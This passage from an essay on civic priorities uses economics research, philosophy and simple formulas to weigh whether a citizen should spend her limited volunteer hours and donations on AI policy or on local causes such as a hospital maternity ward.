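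Deryugina and Marx found no drop in donations to local charities in those same places. If people had a fixed budget for charity, these charities should have lost about as much as the victims gained. The estimates rule out a substitution rate above 16 percent, so for every extra $1 million people gave because of a tornado, other charities lost at most $160,000. The main weakness is that the data covered only charities based in those areas, so the study would have missed a donor who skipped a gift to a national charity based elsewhere.

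In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) tracked individual donors after major appeals for overseas disasters, using records from British accounts through which people give to any charity they choose. Total giving rose. The appeals changed the timing of some donations to other charities but did not reduce the overall amount those charities received. A charity that checked its income only in the weeks around an appeal could easily misjudge the appeal's effect on its donations.

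Other evidence is less reassuring. In *Does One Charitable Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?* (2011), David Reinstein analyzed repeated surveys of American households and found signs that larger donors give less to other causes when they give more to one. This is plausible because someone who plans to give $5,000 a year has a total in mind, whereas $20 given on impulse probably comes from pocket money.

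Appeals about AI also differ from tornado appeals, which come with pictures of ruined houses and address a temporary need. AI groups will ask for money again next year. The disaster research, if it applies to AI at all, applies best to one-time gifts after a shocking event. Regular donors who set an annual budget are the most likely to take money from another cause, and groups working on frontier questions may depend on these donors.

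There seems to be no similar research on time. An hour spent at a zoning hearing might otherwise have gone to watching television or to a shift at the food bank. Studies of participation help a little, but only by showing that people active in one cause are often active in others.

### People who bring one cause into another

Activists often take up a new cause without abandoning the first one. *Social Movement Spillover* (Meyer and Whittier, 1994) shows how the women's movement shaped the American peace movement of the 1980s, including the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Feminists joined as individuals and through coalitions between organizations, bringing ideas about militarism, ways of protesting and a preference for making decisions by consensus. A movement can therefore gain from another's past work, and anyone who counts each activist under only one cause will miss this.

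Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, also co-founded Pull the Plug. The newer group demands legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI, much as climate activists had demanded assemblies on emissions. Global Action Plan supported the February march and organized protests against data centers across Britain that weekend. Transformer's reporter found that many marchers talked about water and energy, and that those he asked had not been following the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which dominated AI news that week.

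American environmental groups took up data centers as an extension of their existing work. Food and Water Action and the League of Conservation Voters already campaigned on water and energy, and they could use the same arguments against data centers. In Memphis, Black-led environmental groups fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data center as they had fought other polluters. An organizer for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida told Capital B that people brought up data centers and utility bills without being asked when he knocked on doors to encourage them to vote.

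Unions, churches and child-safety groups have also mostly approached AI through their existing work. The Teamsters have pushed for laws requiring human drivers in self-driving trucks, and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, began a campaign on AI at work in October 2025. Construction unions often support data centers, which give their members jobs. The Vatican published a note on AI and human dignity in January 2025. Common Sense Media, which started by rating films for parents, backed a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. After the governor vetoed the bill in 2025, the group turned to a ballot initiative.

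What these groups set aside for AI is much harder to establish. Few reports describe any of them dropping another campaign to make room for it, but organizations seldom announce what they have stopped doing. The Teamsters would presumably be defending truck drivers' jobs with or without AI. Common Sense Media is more likely to have made a trade-off, because staff who spend a year on chatbots have less time for social media. AI work that resembles a group's old work probably takes little away from its other causes, but for the same reason it is unlikely to lead the group to questions about frontier AI.

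### Losing people to a party

Movements can also lose people when a friendly party wins. Heaney and Rojas (2011), in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, surveyed 5,398 people at American antiwar demonstrations between 2007 and 2009. The crowds shrank over that period even though the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. Democrats especially stopped coming after their party won Congress and then the presidency. Heaney and Rojas concluded that many of them had been protesting against a Republican government as much as against a war.

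Opponents of data centers may now face the same difficulty. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and the new governors of Ohio and Texas had promised to pause data center construction. Trish reports that about two-thirds of the voters who called data centers a major or crucial factor were Democrats, so many of the movement's supporters could reasonably feel that they have won. But a third were Republicans, and the president still supports the industry. A family living beside a proposed site also has a reason to keep opposing it regardless of party.

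Ohio will be an early test. Governor-elect Amy Acton's pause is conditional, and Austin Baurichter of Conserve Ohio told WVXU that this still leaves the state open for business. His group needs more than 300,000 additional signatures, and after the inauguration it will have to ask Democrats to sign a petition against something their own governor has promised to address.

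## How a citizen could choose between AI policy and other causes

The average American spends 17 minutes a day on organizational, civic and religious activities, or about 100 hours a year. Suppose Marta, the bus driver in Ohio, has 100 hours to give next year. She could spend them trying to keep the maternity ward open, pressing for better AI policy, or doing some of both. Most published advice on such choices is about money or careers, so it does not always fit someone with a few free evenings.

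### Arguments for AI

Much of the case for choosing AI policy comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that AI could take over research and most other work, and perhaps produce a century of progress in a decade. People might then lose control of the systems, a small group might use them to seize power, or someone might use them to design a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours thinks these dangers could lead to human extinction and are worth preparing for even if the chance of such rapid change is only 10 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar case in the US Senate on December 2, 2026, calling AI a national emergency, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

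Supporters also point out how few people work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers that year, up from 400 in 2022. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand, about the same as the staff of one conservation group, the Nature Conservancy. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. In a field this small, some of the easiest useful jobs are probably still undone, so each extra person should achieve more than in a crowded one.

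These counts are less relevant to Marta because they cover professionals. The number of constituents who contact her representative about frontier AI would be more useful to her, but nobody seems to publish it. Judging by the size of the marches, it is small.

The shortage of money may be ending. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. How much of this will go to AI safety is unknown. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens, thinks a donor's dollars are worth more now if a lot of money will reach the donor's favorite charities next year.

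The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic has said its corporate charitable fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. AI companies and investors already spend heavily on elections. The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, an article by a candidate for Congress, says that industry-backed groups spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Money can buy advertising more easily than sincere letters from constituents, so Marta's time may be worth more to an AI campaign than her $50.

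Another reason to choose AI is that legislators are still writing the rules. Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill in January that would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI work until new safety rules exist. If Downs was right that laws and agencies outlast the public interest that produced them, an hour spent on a law while it is still a draft could have effects for decades, including harmful ones if it helps pass a bad law.

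Finally, AI affects other causes. The candidate in The New Republic writes that people experience AI as speeding up problems they already have, such as lost jobs, children's addiction to screens, climate change and the loss of privacy. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might help solve some of these problems if it goes well. On this view, time spent on AI also partly serves other causes. That is plausible, but people who work on campaign finance, education or preventing nuclear war can say the same about their own causes.

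### Arguments for other causes

Malaria is killing people now, and trials have shown that bed nets help prevent it. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents one death for every $2,676 to $7,458 it spends. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for a campaign about frontier AI, because nobody has seen enough such campaigns succeed or fail to measure their effect.

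The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since 1972 that distance makes no difference to the duty to help someone. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he warned that treating extinction as the overriding concern could make today's suffering look trivial. WFTV quotes him describing the new AI fortunes as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty.

Nel Noddings, a philosopher who helped found the ethics of care, disagreed with Singer about distance. In *Caring* (1984), she based obligations on relationships in which one person can look after another and see the response, so a person owes much more to a neighbor than to a stranger abroad. This favors the maternity ward, whose patients Marta may know by name, over malaria nets. Singer and Noddings would therefore recommend different causes to Marta even if both advised her against choosing AI policy.

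Many people, like the truck driver Ron Theusch, doubt that a single citizen can affect AI. Marta can find out who runs the county hospital and speak to them, but advanced AI depends on a few companies and on governments that are afraid of falling behind each other. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* replies that each person has a modest effect, but the public as a whole could have more influence than the companies, because politicians dread being blamed for a disaster after ignoring warnings. It also argues that the US government could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily, since only a few thousand experts have the skills needed and only a handful of factories make the machines.

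80,000 Hours accepts that this would require AI risk to be one of the country's top two or three priorities. AI is nowhere near that position, and Marta controls only her own 100 hours. She cannot use what the public could do together to judge whether her own part is worth her time.

Some people would rather work on AI harms that are already documented than on frontier AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that talk of extinction takes little attention from those harms. Even if that is right, someone who wants to stop biased hiring software should still work on that problem directly.

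### Letting people choose by position

The right choice may differ from person to person. In a 2022 profile of the AI problem for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton recommended it as the best problem for people well placed to contribute. A retired nurse who understands her local hospital's accounts could achieve more at a board meeting than in a campaign about AI. A programmer who can explain to a state legislator how companies test their models may achieve more by working on AI policy.

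Buchak gives a different reason to divide the work. She argues that a cautious giver with good evidence that everyone else is supporting one charity should support another, in case the popular one is less effective. Giving could become similarly concentrated if AI fortunes reshape philanthropy. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits tend to shift their programs toward available funding, which can leave other causes neglected. Small donors might then do the most good by supporting those causes.

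The weakness of this approach is that nobody assigns the jobs. People tend to feel well placed to help in fields they already know, so a new problem with few experienced volunteers could stay short of help however serious it is. A division of labor works better if some people regularly check which problems lack help and are willing to learn a new field.

### What a political act is worth

A simple formula helps to compare political acts:

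V = p × B − c

The value of an act is V = pB − c, where p is the chance that it changes the outcome, B is the benefit if it does, and c is the cost in time or money. Rational ignorance follows if B includes only the citizen's own benefit. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan also include the benefit to everyone else.

Gelman has explained their argument with the example of a voter who has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, in which the better candidate would improve life for each of 300 million Americans by the equivalent of $50.

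$50 × 300,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $1,500

The voter gives the country an expected benefit of $1,500 for perhaps an hour's effort. If she values a stranger's dollar at 10 cents, the vote is worth $150 to her. At the average odds of 1 in 60 million, the expected benefit is $250, which is worth $25 to her. Gelman adds that a vote can affect how strong the winner's mandate seems, and that the same ballot usually includes local races.

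The size of the electorate matters little, because a larger one lowers the chance of casting the deciding vote but raises the number of people who benefit. Suppose a town has 2,000 voters and 4,000 residents, and the "yes" share in a ballot measure is equally likely to fall anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. The chance of a tie is then about 1 in 400. If the right result is worth $50 to each resident, a vote is worth $50 × 4,000 ÷ 400 = $500. In a state with a thousand times as many voters and residents, the chance of a tie is 1 in 400,000, and a vote is still worth $500. So a local vote on a data center can be well worth casting, though mostly for local reasons.

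The calculation so far assumes the voter knows which side is better. If she has a 60 percent chance of being right, she also has a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, and the $1,500 shrinks to (0.6 − 0.4) × $1,500 = $300. At 50 percent it is zero. This adjustment matters a great deal for AI because specialists disagree about which policies would help.

It also gives Marta a better reason to read. If 20 hours of reading raised her chance of being right from 60 to 80 percent, the value of her vote would rise from $300 to $900. The $600 gain is more than the $400 her time would cost at $20 an hour. At the average odds, the gain is only $100, so the reading would not be worth her time unless she also used it to persuade other people.

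The formula can also address the doubt that one person has any power. Suppose a million people call Congress about an AI bill, and together they raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. On average, each caller raises the chance by 1 in 100 million. If the bill is worth $50 to each of 300 million people, the average call is worth $150, which is a lot for five minutes. However, the one percentage point is an invented figure, and the ten-thousandth call to an office probably adds less than the tenth. A call that will almost certainly change nothing can still be worthwhile, but only if B is that large.

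### One cause or several

In a 1997 *Slate* article, the economist Steven Landsburg argued that small donors should give everything to one charity. Someone who gives $100 to CARE, which fights hunger, has judged this a better use of the money than cancer research. World hunger is so large that her gift leaves it practically unchanged, so the same judgment should apply to her next $100. Investors have reason to diversify because a modest purchase can fill a gap in a portfolio, whereas an ordinary donor's gift is too small to meet the need for food aid.

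Suppose two charities already have x and y dollars, and a donor adds small amounts a and b. The total good U changes by approximately

U<sub>x</sub> × a + U<sub>y</sub> × b

where U<sub>x</sub> and U<sub>y</sub> are the good that one more dollar does at each charity. If a and b must add up to a fixed budget, the donor does the most good by putting all of it wherever a dollar does more. *The one charity theorem* gives a short proof along these lines. It depends on the budget being small, since a large gift would change U<sub>x</sub> and U<sub>y</sub> themselves.

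One reply is that donors don't know which charity is better. Landsburg would include this uncertainty in each charity's estimate and still choose the charity with the higher estimate. Buchak disagrees, and gives the example of a donor who has $200 and two charities to choose from. At each charity, $100 will do either 1 or 2 units of good. Suppose the chances are even and the two charities' results are independent. If the donor gives everything to one charity, she achieves 2 or 4 units with equal probability. If she splits the money, she achieves 2 units a quarter of the time, 3 half the time and 4 a quarter of the time. The average is 3 either way, but splitting the money makes the worst result half as likely.

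Buchak thinks it can be rational to give worse outcomes extra weight, for example by squaring the probability of each improvement on the worst case. Giving everything to one charity is then worth 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5, and splitting is worth 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) replies that people should not be risk-averse with other people's welfare and should maximize the expected benefit. He thinks the best remaining reasons for spreading donations apply mainly to large grant-makers. Snowden seems right that a donor who splits her money only to avoid feeling she wasted it is protecting herself more than the recipients.

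Suppose that a tested program is certain to do a little good, that another program slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and that the two do equal good on average. Buchak's approach has the surprising result that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes should prefer the second program, because it helps where things would be worst. Someone who dislikes ambiguity, meaning probabilities that nobody can pin down, has reason to prefer the first. Buchak's examples of catastrophe are nuclear war and pandemics, but AI policy can also aim to lower the chance of a catastrophe, and the probabilities involved are highly ambiguous. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours cites, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent on average, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38 percent.

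Fairness is another possible reason to spread effort, but a weak one for a single citizen like Marta. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Malaria patients and people at risk from AI may both have claims on Marta, but whether they are treated fairly depends on what they get from everyone, and she supplies very little of it. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* also rejects splitting gifts just to show support for several charities, arguing that a donor who believes in a mission should want someone to accomplish it.

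People may also give more in total if they can give to several causes. The journalist Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, told Landsburg that he knew nobody with a fixed charity budget. The research on disaster appeals partly supports him. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences*, accepts that giving to one charity is best for a single decision but thinks spreading donations might keep a donor motivated to give in later years. This effect may matter even more for volunteers, who can burn out.

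### A hundred hours

Diminishing returns are a stronger reason for Marta to split her time between AI policy and the hospital than for a donor to split $100. A state senator's office learns something new from her first letter but little from her ninth.

If every hour is worth 3 units for AI and 2 for the hospital, 100 hours on AI yield 300 units and an even split yields 250, so Landsburg's advice is right in this case. Suppose instead that each hour adds less than the one before, so that a hours on AI yield 30 × √a units and b hours on the hospital yield 20 × √b. The next hour is then worth 15/√a for AI and 10/√b for the hospital. Marta should move hours to the cause with the higher figure until the two are equal, which happens when a is 2.25 times b. That gives about 69 hours to AI and 31 to the hospital.

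| Value of the hours | Best split (A and B) | Yield of best split | Yield of even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 units an hour | 100 and 0 | 300 | 250 |
| 30√a and 20√b | 69 and 31 | 361 | 354 |
| 15√a and 20√b | 36 and 64 | 250 | 247 |

Halving the weight on AI in the last row moves 33 of the 100 hours to the hospital. If returns were constant, halving the value of an hour on AI to 1.5 units would move all 100. With diminishing returns, an even split comes within about 2 percent of the best result under either weight, so someone who can't decide between them loses very little by dividing her time equally.

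The weights are invented, and the main disagreement is over what they should be. Suppose the weight is proportional to the chance of extinction, and 30 is right for someone who accepts the AI experts' 3 percent. Someone who accepts the forecasters' 0.38 percent would then use a weight of 3.8 and give AI between three and four hours out of 100. 80,000 Hours itself says that uncertainty about how fast the world will change because of AI makes AI harder to weigh against problems such as factory farming. Marta can use the formulas to work out what her beliefs imply, but she still has to judge how much a safer AI industry is worth compared with a maternity ward.

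The square root also leaves out the time it takes to become useful. If Marta needs 10 hours to learn about each cause, she should still divide her time. But with weights of 30 and 20, she does better by concentrating on AI once the learning takes more than about 24 hours per cause, because dividing her time would mean preparing twice. Someone who already knows the hospital well could reach the opposite conclusion from the same weights.

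### Acts that hardly compete

Some political acts take so little time that Marta does not need to choose between causes. If she is already at a town hall to talk about the hospital, she can also ask the candidate about who should have the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The candidate in The New Republic had planned not to raise AI for the first few months, but voters asked about it at every event in the first week.

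Other small acts include telling friends about a concern, which 80,000 Hours recommends, and contacting Congress. *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* is one of 52 issues on 5 Calls, a website that helps Americans call their representatives. Food & Water Watch, which mostly works on food, water and climate, offers a ready-made letter titled *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, so its supporters can act on AI without joining another organization. Legislators' offices know that ready-made letters take little effort to send, so a few sentences in Marta's own words would probably count for more and take about ten minutes.

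Organizing a petition, attending hearings for months, or learning enough to advise a legislator does compete with other causes. A donation from a fixed annual budget does too, and a vote for a candidate can, since Marta has only one vote for each office.

Even a question at a town hall can take time from another cause, though asking it requires little effort. At one meeting in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, a third of the questions were about AI. A candidate with an hour to answer questions would have had less time for those about hospitals.
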